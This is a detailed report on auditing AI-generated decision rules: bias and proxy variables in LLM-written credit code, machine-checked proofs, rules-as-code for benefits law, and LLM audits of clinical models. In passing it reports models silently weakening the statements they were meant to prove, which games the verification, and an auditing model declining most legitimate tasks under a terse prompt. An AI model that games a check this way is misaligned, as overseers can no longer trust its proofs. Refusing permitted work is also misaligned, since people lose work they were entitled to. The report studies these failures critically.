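Both benchmarks are limited because their prompts list gender or race among the available facts, which may encourage a model to use them. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, measured how much the instructions matter. They had GPT-4o write 100 credit rules for each version of the prompt and ran the rules on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. They then changed only each applicant's sex and ran the rules again. They counted a rule as biased if the change altered the result for more than about 10% of applicants.

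| Instruction about the nine available fields | Rules biased by sex |
|---|---|
| Use all of them | 62% |
| Choose the essential ones | 21% |
| First list what a credit check needs, then choose | 1% |
| The same, with a note that sex is a protected attribute | 0% |

Forcing the model to use every field inflates the share of biased rules, but letting it choose did not always remove the bias. On census data about income, 78% of the rules it wrote with that choice were biased by sex and 93% by marital status. On data about reoffending, asking the model to start by listing what it needed raised the share of rules biased by race from 7% to 80%. Only the note about protected attributes worked everywhere, reducing the share of biased rules to zero for every attribute tested. Gemini showed a similar pattern in the tests where it could choose its inputs.

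That zero means that the rules no longer respond to the attribute itself, but they may still respond to other fields that carry the same information. The census table, for example, has a family relationship field whose values include "husband" and "wife". A rule that favours husbands would pass a test that changes a person's sex from male to female but leaves "husband" as it is.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the open models that Sun and colleagues tested are small, so these results do not show how often the best models of late 2026 write such conditions. Stronger models may well avoid gender more reliably, since even GPT-4o did so when clearly instructed, but avoiding gender would not solve the problem of substitute fields.

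An auditor who reads one rule also can't tell how it might have differed for another requester. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models purely technical tasks along with a description of the user's nationality, gender and experience. With these descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct 1.5 percentage points less often on average than with a neutral prompt, while GPT-OSS-120B's were correct 3.4 to 5.7 points more often. An auditor could detect such a difference only by generating the rule again with different descriptions of the official who asked for it.

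### Why readers miss proxies

The static check would not flag the benefits rule, because none of the rule's three inputs is on a list of sensitive attributes. It would also pass the founder-screening condition on top-50 universities. FairCoder's check catches a rule that gives points for parents with a PhD, but not one that gives points for a university that children of such parents are more likely to attend. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are conservative because they leave out proxies.

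People have the same blind spot. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people judged loan applications with the help of a deliberately biased model. In the first ten applications, the model approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. One version of the model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college, and participants who worked with this version were not shown the applicant's gender. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the prediction. Because the model was a logistic regression, the chart reflected its actual weights.

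The chart helped people recognise the unfairness when one of its bars was labelled "gender". When that bar was labelled "university", the chart had no significant effect on how fair people thought the model was. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who did not see it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people justify the model's decisions to themselves.

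More information about the proxy did help. In a second round, participants who learned that the model had approved too few women and saw which colleges were associated with women became more likely to call the university version unfair. Those who also had the chart approved more women. Telling participants that the model was biased, without the chart or the link between colleges and gender, made no significant difference.

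The participants were again members of the public, and the researchers had invented the applicants' genders and universities. An experienced auditor would probably be more suspicious of a women's college than the participants were. But "under 6 months at the address" contains no such clue, and the participants in the experiment lacked a fact about the applicants that they could not have learned from the formula, however carefully they read it.

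### What data a proxy test needs

To test the address condition, an auditor needs the rule's inputs for a representative set of applicants, including those it did not flag, and needs to know which of them are recent immigrants. Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 applications:

| | Recent immigrants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Income under 12,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
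| Income under 12,000 and under 6 months at the address | 300 | 450 |
| Share of low-income applicants that the address condition selects | 60% | 15% |

Comparing people with similarly low incomes separates the effect of the address condition from that of the income condition. Low-income immigrants are four times as likely as other low-income applicants to meet the address condition. This shows that the condition works as a proxy for immigrant status, but not whether the office has a good reason to use it.

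To judge whether the address condition helps find errors, the auditor also needs outcomes from a random sample of low-income applications, flagged or not. If 10% of both recent movers and settled applicants made mistakes, the condition finds no extra errors and only shifts the burden of review onto immigrants. If the figures were 20% and 5%, the condition would help find errors, and the office would have to decide whether that justifies the burden. The office should also compare movers with settled applicants separately among immigrants and among other applicants, since moving might predict mistakes only in the second group.

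Protected attributes are often the hardest data to get. US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the original records behind Goyal and colleagues' loan data did not include it, and they had to invent it. An organisation that avoids collecting such information to prevent direct discrimination also makes indirect discrimination harder to measure. It could keep the attribute in a separate file that the rule cannot use, or ask a sample of applicants to volunteer it. That sample may be unrepresentative if the people with most reason to worry about discrimination are the least willing to answer.

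For the founder rule, the auditor would need each founder's family income or parents' education. Statistics about who attends top universities could show whether the university condition is likely to favour wealthy families, but not how strongly it does so among founders who have already sold a company, the only group the rule can select.

An auditor can start by measuring how closely each input is related to the protected attribute. Goyal and colleagues did this to confirm that university was the only strong proxy for gender in their data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with gender was at least 0.417 for university and at most 0.082 for the other categories shown to participants. Checking one field at a time can miss combinations of fields that together identify a group. To look for these, the auditor can train a model to predict the protected attribute from all of the rule's inputs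 at once.

The length of the rule makes a practical difference here. The benefits program has three inputs to investigate, while an AutoML model might have hundreds. The CORELS list uses only age, sex and prior offences. Any reader can see its condition on sex, but race does not appear in the list. Rudin notes that age and criminal history were correlated with race in all of the reoffending datasets, so an auditor would need to know the defendants' race to find out how much the list's predictions differ by race.

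## What can be proved about a rule

A test shows only how a rule treats the cases somebody tried, and someone reading the rule may never think of the case that matters. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Few organisations use it, because until recently people had to write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of code.

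### Letting the AI write the proof

Language models can now write such proofs. Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects this to make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The model's mistakes matter little because a proof checker, a small program that tests every step against the rules of logic, rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. The physicist Max Tegmark makes the same case in a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025). He says that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and that 300 lines of Python are enough to check one.

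Leonardo de Moura, who leads the development of the programming language and proof checker Lean, adds some conditions in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The checker should be small enough for people to audit completely and should not come from the company that supplies the AI, and other teams should write their own versions of it as a cross-check. De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. The AI model Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte.

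Under this proposal, people have to trust only the specification and the proof checker. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) adds that the compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, also needs a proof. Kleppmann and de Moura expect writing the specification to become the difficult part. Kleppmann considers this progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

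That is clearly true of an operating system, but less so of a three-line decision rule, whose complete specification would be about as long as the rule. For short rules, partial specifications are more useful, each stating one thing the rule must always or never do.

### A proof about the benefits rule

Suppose the benefits office demands that one more missed deadline must never remove a flag. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, the demand looks like this:

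```
lemma OneMoreDeadline(income: int, months: int, missed: int)
  requires Flag(income, months, missed)
  ensures Flag(income, months, missed + 1)
```

The `requires` line states what the proof may assume, and the `ensures` line states what it must show. No set of tests can cover every possible number. But the rule uses the three numbers only to answer three yes/no questions, so there are just 2³ = 8 cases:

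| Income under 12,000 | Under 6 months at address | Fewer than two missed deadlines | Two or more missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No flag | Flag |
| No | Yes | No flag | Flag |
| Yes | No | No flag | Flag |
| Yes | Yes | Flag | Flag |

Missing another deadline doesn't change an applicant's income or time at the address, so the applicant stays in the same row. It raises the number of missed deadlines, so the applicant either stays in the same column or moves one column to the right. No row has a flag on the left and none on the right, which proves the lemma.

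Dafny passes such questions to a solver, a program that looks for a counterexample. Here, a counterexample is an applicant who has a flag and would lose it by missing another deadline. If the solver shows that no such applicant exists, the lemma is proved. If the code contained `== 2` instead of `>= 2`, the solver might return a well-paid, settled applicant whose flag disappears at the third missed deadline. The same method would have exposed the upper limit on creatinine in AgentScore's heart-failure checklist, without anyone first having to think of a patient who would reveal it.

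A solver can also compare two versions of a rule. De Moura recommends using a simple program that is obviously correct as the specification for a more complicated one. The office could treat its short program as the specification for the points table, and the solver would confirm that both flag the same five of the eight cases. For the altered table that gives one point per missed deadline, the solver would return an applicant whom the table flags and the short program does not.

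However, the lemma is a weak specification. The faulty version with `> 2` satisfies it, and so would a rule that flags everyone or one that flags nobody. The office could exclude these rules by also requiring that two missed deadlines always lead to a flag, and that a settled applicant with no missed deadlines never gets one.

### When a blank counts as zero

Now suppose the database stores a missing income as 0. An applicant earns 30,000, moved three months ago, has missed no deadlines and left the income field empty. The program reads 0, treats the applicant as poor and flags the application, which it would not have done with the correct figure. The lemma is still true because it covers every whole number, including 0, so Dafny would accept the same proof.

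The office could instead store income as either a number or a separate value meaning "missing". Dafny would then reject any comparison with 12,000 until someone specified in the code what to do with a missing value. The office could also require that an applicant with a missing income is flagged only after two missed deadlines, and the solver could prove or refute that the rule meets this requirement.

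This works only if an income field left blank is still blank when it reaches the rule. If another program has already changed it to 0, no proof about the rule can show whether the applicant had no income or didn't answer. A checker therefore has to trace the data back to the application form as well as check the proof.

### How hard each kind of rule is to verify

Eight cases are easy to check, but larger models can have far too many. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how the difficulty of several questions grows with model size. It compares decision trees, linear models (which include scoring rules) and ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose units output either zero or a positive number.

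| Question about a decision | Tree | Linear score | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| How few facts must change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many possible cases get the same result? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

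"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for the hard questions, and most researchers believe none exists. For the NP-complete and coNP-complete questions, this belief is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The results assume that every input is a yes/no fact and that no path through a tree tests the same input twice. They also describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to check.

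Checking whether certain facts settle a decision is the closest to a typical proof. Suppose two missed deadlines must always lead to a flag. In a tree, a checker follows every branch compatible with two missed deadlines and looks at the result at the end of each. In a points table, the checker gives every other condition its lowest score and checks whether the total still leads to a flag. In a ReLU network, each unit can be on or off, and each pattern of units gives a different formula. Fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 1.1 quadrillion. Verification software can often rule out many of them at once, but not always.

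Neither trees nor linear scores are easier on every question. Counting how many possible applicants a linear score would flag is hard in general, but only because the weights can be long numbers. If each condition is worth a few whole points, a computer can do the count by adding the conditions one at a time and tracking how many combinations reach each total.

An ensemble can be hard to verify even if each of its trees is tiny. A logic puzzle might have 300 requirements, each met if at least one of three facts has the value it needs. A tree with three questions can return 1 if its requirement is met and 0 if not, so the average of all 300 trees is 1 only for an applicant who meets every requirement. A fast way to tell whether such an ensemble ever returns 1 would therefore be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this kind, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

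An office can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting how its software builds the ensemble. If no model's risk estimate rises with income, and no stacking weight is negative, the combined score cannot rise with income. These restrictions would have ruled out, without any search through cases, the earlier ensemble that flagged an applicant for earning more.

Unrestricted programs are the hardest to prove things about. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program could start an arbitrary calculation and flag the applicant only if the calculation ends. To determine whether the program ever flags anyone, an algorithm would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that for every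 calculation. People can still prove things about particular programs, as they did for seL4, but no method is guaranteed to work on all of them.

So being code doesn't by itself make a rule easier to verify than learned weights. A ReLU network of fixed size always finishes and has a finite number of patterns to check, neither of which is guaranteed for unrestricted Python. Generated code is easier to verify if it is short and the generator may use only comparisons, sums, "and" and "or", with no loops. For instance, a CLIPPER program with 13 rules has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of matching and non-matching rules, which a computer can check almost instantly. A long program in the same restricted language could still encode the logic puzzle.

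Code also makes some requirements easier to state. The lemma about missed deadlines refers to a number in a named field. To state the same lemma for a language model that reads each application as text, somebody would first have to define which texts describe the same applicant with one more missed deadline. This problem doesn't arise for a small network that takes the same fields as the program.

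### Moving a network's knowledge into code

Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, having them write these down as verified software, and deploying only the software, so that nobody has to verify the large networks themselves. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out how to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the program and check it rather than put him at the controls.

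This depends on how much of its knowledge a network can express as code. Tegmark points out that cats can't write code and people can write down only a modest part of what they know, and he conjectures that the share grows with intelligence. The talk gives no measurements to support this. Even if the conjecture is true, expressing knowledge as code does not prove the code right. A network might have learned that people who have just moved make more mistakes on their forms, and it could export this as the address condition. Being able to read the condition would help an auditor, but no proof could show that recent movers make more mistakes.

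### How often models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models, usually giving each model five attempts per task and returning the error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
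|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for the language Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark, who worked on the benchmark, quotes the figures in the right-hand column in the talk. The middle column is more relevant to an office that uses one model. The talk also describes a rise from 68% to 96% within about a year on the easier task of proving existing code correct, but the 68% is from one model and the 96% combines results from several. The best single model in the later test reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

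*AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models matching specifications in the same three languages and also found Dafny the easiest, because its solver does more of the proof automatically. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming competition problems, using Verus. The strongest model wrote correct ordinary code for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a valid proof for 13.8%. It completed the whole task for 6.8%.

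Models can do much better with more time and some guidance. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, checking its work with a proof assistant as it went. A comparable proof had taken the essay's author several months by hand.

Most decision rules are far simpler than a compiler or a competition problem. A solver can prove the lemma about missed deadlines without help from a language model, and the same is probably true of most requirements for a short points table. For rules of this size, writing a specification that captures what the office wants is now harder than proving that the rule meets it.

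### Empty and weak specifications

A program can pass verification without anything having checked that its answers are right. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a standard set of programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. For those, Dafny had checked basic properties, such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answers were right. Another 3.4% had an `ensures` line that did not refer to a separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that did.

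This is partly because the example in the system's prompt had no `ensures` line either. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that an `ensures` line can be meaningful without referring to a separate document. Even so, anyone who read only that Dafny had "verified" 99.1% of the programs would have badly misunderstood what it had proved.

Their own system requires a reference to the specification, but the specification can still be too weak. Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. In experiments with Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on a harder set. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

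Passing the tests didn't make the specifications sound either. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full checks to 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests on the harder set. These checks include whether the specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed. The rest may well have been good programs, but their proofs guaranteed less than the task required.

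People and models both write weak specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their models' successes by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. According to the essay on the compiler proof, models also sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. Bursuc and colleagues blocked changes to the specification and rejected proofs that used a command to switch off the checker.

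The order in which a model writes the code and the specification also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared specifications that models wrote for correct programs. The verifier proved 22.7% of the specifications based on the code alone, and 9.3% of those based on the written requirement and the function's name and inputs, without its code. The higher figure is not necessarily better, because models that had only the code tended to copy what it did. If the benefits program contained `> 2` by mistake, a specification based on its code would probably contain `> 2` as well, and the proof would succeed.

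The office should therefore settle the specification before the model writes any code, and have someone other than the model approve it. It can also test the specification by checking obviously wrong rules against it, such as one that flags everyone. If any of them pass, the specification is too weak.

### Which demands a proof can settle

| Demand on the benefits rule | Can a proof settle it? |
|---|---|
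| It applies the income limit in the law | Yes, once someone has written the limit as a formula |
| One more missed deadline never removes a flag | Yes |
| Changing an applicant's sex never changes the result | Yes, but proxies may remain |
| Flagged applications contain more errors than others | No, this needs data on outcomes |
| The address condition treats immigrants fairly | No, this needs data and a judgement |

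A proof that an attribute doesn't affect a rule's decisions is stronger than Chen, Tang and Storer's test on 1,000 loan applicants, because it covers every possible applicant. The proof is trivial if the rule never reads that attribute. Like the test, however, it doesn't detect whether the rule uses proxies, which are other attributes that correlate with the one in question.

Other requirements of this kind concern the rule's output. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating tax law into a restricted formal language and using a solver to check whether any input makes the tax owed negative. If the solver finds such an input, either the translation or the law contains a mistake.

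The requirement that the flag predict error can also be written precisely, as P(error | flagged) > P(error). But whether this holds depends on the applicants, and the code contains no information about how many of them make mistakes. The same rule could meet the requirement one year and fail it the next without any change to the code.

The office also has to decide what counts as an error. Blake reports in the Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that US states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. The official payment error rate, 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and most of the errors are unintentional. A flag that predicts these errors well will therefore pick out some people the state owes money. If a flag delays payment, those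 people will wait even longer.

De Moura acknowledges that someone has to decide what "correct" means, and that a specification for a medical device or a voting system includes values as well as logic. Publishing the specification lets people see what the office chose, though it doesn't settle disagreements about that choice.

### Turning benefits law into code

Eligibility law looks like the best candidate for proof, because a legislature has already stated in words what the rule must do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) traces the idea to 1986, when researchers encoded the British Nationality Act in the logic language Prolog. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a "Better Rules" programme in 2018, France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law, and New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming in 2020. People wrote these versions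 by hand, which is slow, so researchers have tried using language models.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments by Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute. In one, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying only on its training, it got none of the income and asset limits right, though it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. When the researchers also gave it relevant passages from the official manuals, it got everything right except a few values. One mistake arose because the collection lacked the needed passage and the model answered anyway.

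Writing the program was harder. It had to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work, and the researchers supplied the relevant policy text. With a short prompt, the model wrote code that crashed because it used a `school_status` value it had never collected. When the model worked in stages, from a summary to an outline to code, the mistakes from each stage accumulated. The outline exempted every caretaker without checking whether the person looked after a child under six or someone incapacitated, and the final program did not run.

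A detailed prompt gave the best result, but the researchers rated the program's output only "partially correct". That prompt also told the model to choose default values for optional inputs, so the model decided how the program treats a blank. The agency should make that decision.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones would probably write better code, but knowledge of the rules is still a weak point. In June 2026, the best model tested in Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions about SNAP correctly. The benchmark tested question answering rather than writing code from a supplied text, but the result is a good reason to give the model the current manual.

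Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a model to write the specification and a solver to apply it. OpenAI's o1 translated the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, into formulas such as this one:

```
Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize),
        Not(Applicant_Eligible))
```

The solver then checked whether the reason an agency had given for a decision was consistent with the law. In one case, a person living alone had a monthly income of $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit, so the agency's reason for ending the benefits was valid. The researchers took 50 such cases and made a second version of each with the decision reversed. The solver gave the expected answer about 98% of the time.

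This test is easier than it sounds. The formula makes it plain that a high income can be a reason to deny benefits but not to grant them. o1 translated both the law and the agency's explanation, so it could make the same mistake in both, and the solver would then find them consistent. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla are clear that the system checks the justification and not the decision. If the agency had recorded the wrong income, its explanation would still pass.

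Mistakes in translating written rules into code can be hard to notice. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model turned four written statements into code. Three of the results ran and passed as correct but were wrong. One measured the distance to a satellite along the Earth's surface and ignored its altitude, and another contained a check that was always true. Running cases with known answers exposed the faults.

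A solver can help find such cases. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine models formalise the same EU provisions and compared the versions by the decisions they encode. An agency could do this with its own law, use a solver to find an applicant for whom two versions give different decisions, and give that case to a lawyer. This will not reveal a mistake that all the versions share, so the agency also needs evidence from outside the models. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tests rules against records that the system had no part in producing.

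The law also changes. The same paper cites a finding that language models asked to work a single amendment into the text of a German statute got the new text exactly right only half the time. If a model misses an amendment, the agency could have a valid proof that its program applies an income limit that is no longer in force.

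## Auditing learned weights by querying and computing

Anyone who can submit cases to a trained neural network can run experiments on it, because it is a fixed function, just as the benefits program is. Comparisons with generated rules usually treat learned weights as the hard case, since nobody can read a decision off thousands of weights and proving something about a network takes impractically long in the worst case. In November 2026, two studies measured how much a language model could find out about prediction models by experimenting on them.

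### What predictions reveal

Auditors of prediction models often work in log-odds instead of probabilities. If p is the predicted probability of an outcome, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Many models, including logistic regression, add up the effects of their inputs on this scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 20% risk to 40%, but a 1% risk to only 2.7%.

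The simplest experiment changes one input and holds the others fixed. Changing two inputs shows whether they interact. Suppose the benefits office replaces its program with a small neural network, and an auditor submits four applicants who differ only in income and time at the address. The network returns these log-odds of an error:

| | Settled | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | −3.0 | −2.8 |
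| Low income | −2.5 | −1.0 |

For an applicant with a higher income, a recent move adds 0.2. If it also added 0.2 for an applicant with a low income, the result would be −2.3, a risk of 9%, but the network gives −1.0, a risk of 27%. With four queries, the auditor has found that the network combines income and address much like the "and" in the office's program.

The pattern might differ for applicants with missed deadlines, so the auditor needs many more queries and a way to summarise the answers. A surrogate model does this. It might add up a constant, a multiple of each input, some products of two inputs, and some "hinge" terms of the form β × max(x − k, 0), which have no effect until x passes k. The usual measure of its fit is

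R² = 1 − Σ(model − surrogate)² / Σ(model − model's average)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that always gives the model's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a serious fault that affects a small group. Suppose the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, and the surrogate is perfect except that it ignores a distortion of 1.6 affecting 4% of people. The error has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 × 1.6², or about 0.10, and the total variance is 4, so R² is still about 0.975.

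An auditor therefore also searches for subgroups that depart from the general pattern. One way is to fit a surrogate without product terms, so that each input has a separate effect, and then look for groups for which the model's predictions are consistently higher or lower than the surrogate's. With 25 yes/no facts, there are 2,300 groups of people who share a particular three of them, and a computer can check them all.

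### Reading and querying networks of simulated patients

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether a language model could do this work and what access it needed. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained neural networks to predict death within a month. In some simulations, the risk rose once a laboratory value passed 6. In others, it rose when two laboratory values were both high. Control simulations had neither pattern. The laboratory values had neutral names, so medical knowledge did not help.

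The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which had to write a surrogate for each network. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as recovered if its effect in the surrogate had the right sign and at least half its strength in the network. They first put the weights in the prompt and gave Astra no tools:

| Weights in the network | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered |
|---|---|---|
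| 353 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Astra also recovered half-strength versions of both relationships in all six runs on the smallest networks. On the largest networks, even its successes were rough, with thresholds between 0.52 and 1.43 times their true strength. When it failed, it wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned. It worked out how risk changed around one mid-range patient and applied that slope to everyone. The slope was correct for that patient but described the others poorly.

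Liu and Yang then gave Astra a tool that ran short pieces of code. In some runs the tool held the network's weights, and in others it returned only the network's predictions. Astra now succeeded in all 39 runs with a planted relationship, even when the network had 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on control networks. A typical run took 13 minutes.

Twelve of the 39 successful runs had only black-box access. In those runs, the relationships in the surrogates were 0.97 to 1.10 times their true strength, so seeing the weights brought no measurable benefit. A hospital could run a black-box audit without asking the supplier for the model file.

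This result may depend on the kind of network. Liu and Yang note that clinical networks with few inputs and smooth responses may be easier to learn about from queries. A program's responses can be much less smooth. If a program contained a condition that flagged one particular postcode, an auditor could submit thousands of applicants without including that postcode, while anyone reading the code would see the condition at once. So for some faults, querying is the better way to audit a small network, even though reading is better for code.

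### Deaths missing from the records

Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra could find a group whose risk a network underestimated. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when patients go home to die. A network trained on these records gave the women log-odds of death 1.6 lower than a network trained on accurate records did, enough to make a 30% risk look like 8%.

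With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three without the weights, and placed its boundaries almost exactly. It raised one false alarm in six runs on the network trained on accurate records. A script that searched every combination of up to three conditions, with an optional age limit, found the group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed that search knowing the group's form. A different script, based on a decision tree, missed the group.

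Finding the group doesn't show that any deaths are missing, because older women farmers might really survive more often. An auditor would have to find out how the hospital learned about deaths after patients went home.

How often Astra declined a task depended heavily on the wording. Without tools, and with only a one-sentence general instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, objecting that nobody can call a group's risk too low without saying what it should be. That is correct, but a human auditor would choose a reference and proceed. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to do the same, it declined none of 24 tasks. Anyone who relies on such an audit should therefore ask for the instructions and the chosen reference along with the findings.

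Astra was weakest at repairing the network. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the women's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. Without a calculator or a stated tolerance, it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds in all three runs. This minimises the largest error for any patient but doesn't repair the network. With both, it raised the women's log-odds by about 1.5 and shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better by changing 29 of the network's 209 parameters.

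If the hospital controls the software around the network, it could leave the weights alone and add a line of code that raises the log-odds for women farmers over 65. A reader could check that line more easily than 29 altered weights.

### Planted flaws in stroke models

For a more realistic test, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data on 19,435 patients from the International Stroke Trial. They trained four kinds of model to predict death and, separately, the combined outcome of death or dependency. The models were a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs.

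They then made three altered copies of each of the eight models, with one flaw per copy:

- The log-odds were 1.0 too low for patients who met two or three conditions.
- The effect of an established risk factor pointed the wrong way.
- The log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on models that had one. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence is 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it put the planted flaw first in its list of problems.

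A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to supply its own. An auditor who already suspects a particular kind of fault should probably write a script too. A language model would be more valuable for faults that nobody had thought to look for, but this study doesn't show whether it can find them, because the prompt asked for exactly these three kinds of problem, although it never mentioned planted flaws.

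Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for those fitted by conventional statistics, but they were longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. People in the apartment-price experiments struggled with eight coefficients, so nobody is likely to understand a stroke model by reading 128 terms, although a computer can test them. The surrogates were least accurate for the neural networks, with an average error of 0.27. An error of that size can turn a risk of 20% into 25%, so the surrogate would be a poor substitute for the network when deciding about one patient.

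### Why 60% of reports failed but only 15% were missing

Astra found nearly every planted flaw, but it also reported many other problems. The 96 runs produced 1,132 reports, and a program could check 1,089 of them. To pass, a reported jump or group difference had to measure at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise a risk of 20% to 24%. A report of a reversed risk factor passed if the factor lowered predicted risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did.

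They then looked at what the failed reports described:

| Result for the checkable reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The 60% includes everything that failed the check, while the 15% includes only reports that matched nothing Liu and Yang could find in the model. Most of the difference comes from small jumps in the two tree-based model types, whose predictions move in steps by design. The median jump was 0.15, which raises a 20% risk to 22.5%. Reports of these small jumps are accurate, but a reviewer would usually gain nothing from reading them.

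The 15% figure is less certain because Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results. Some of those 164 reports might hold for a narrow type of patient. On the other hand, the "too small" category has no minimum size, so Astra gets credit for even negligible jumps.

A long list of reported problems is no evidence that a model is faulty, since there were more reports per run on the unaltered models (17.3) than on the flawed ones (10.0). Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on unaltered models. In six of those runs, the first problem it reported passed the check, and in 11 that problem was not found in the model.

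Suppose one model in ten had a flaw as large as the planted ones, and an auditor followed up only the first report on each of 100 models. At these rates, about ten reports would describe a serious flaw and about 79 would concern sound models. Checking each report automatically would cut the 79 to a little over 20, some of which might describe natural oddities worth a look. This check needs no patient outcomes and should be done before a person sees the list.

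The neural networks produced 4.1 reports per run, compared with 22.5 for the explainable boosting machines and 19.0 for the gradient-boosted trees. The auditor therefore had fewer reports to sort through for learned weights than for models built from small, readable parts.

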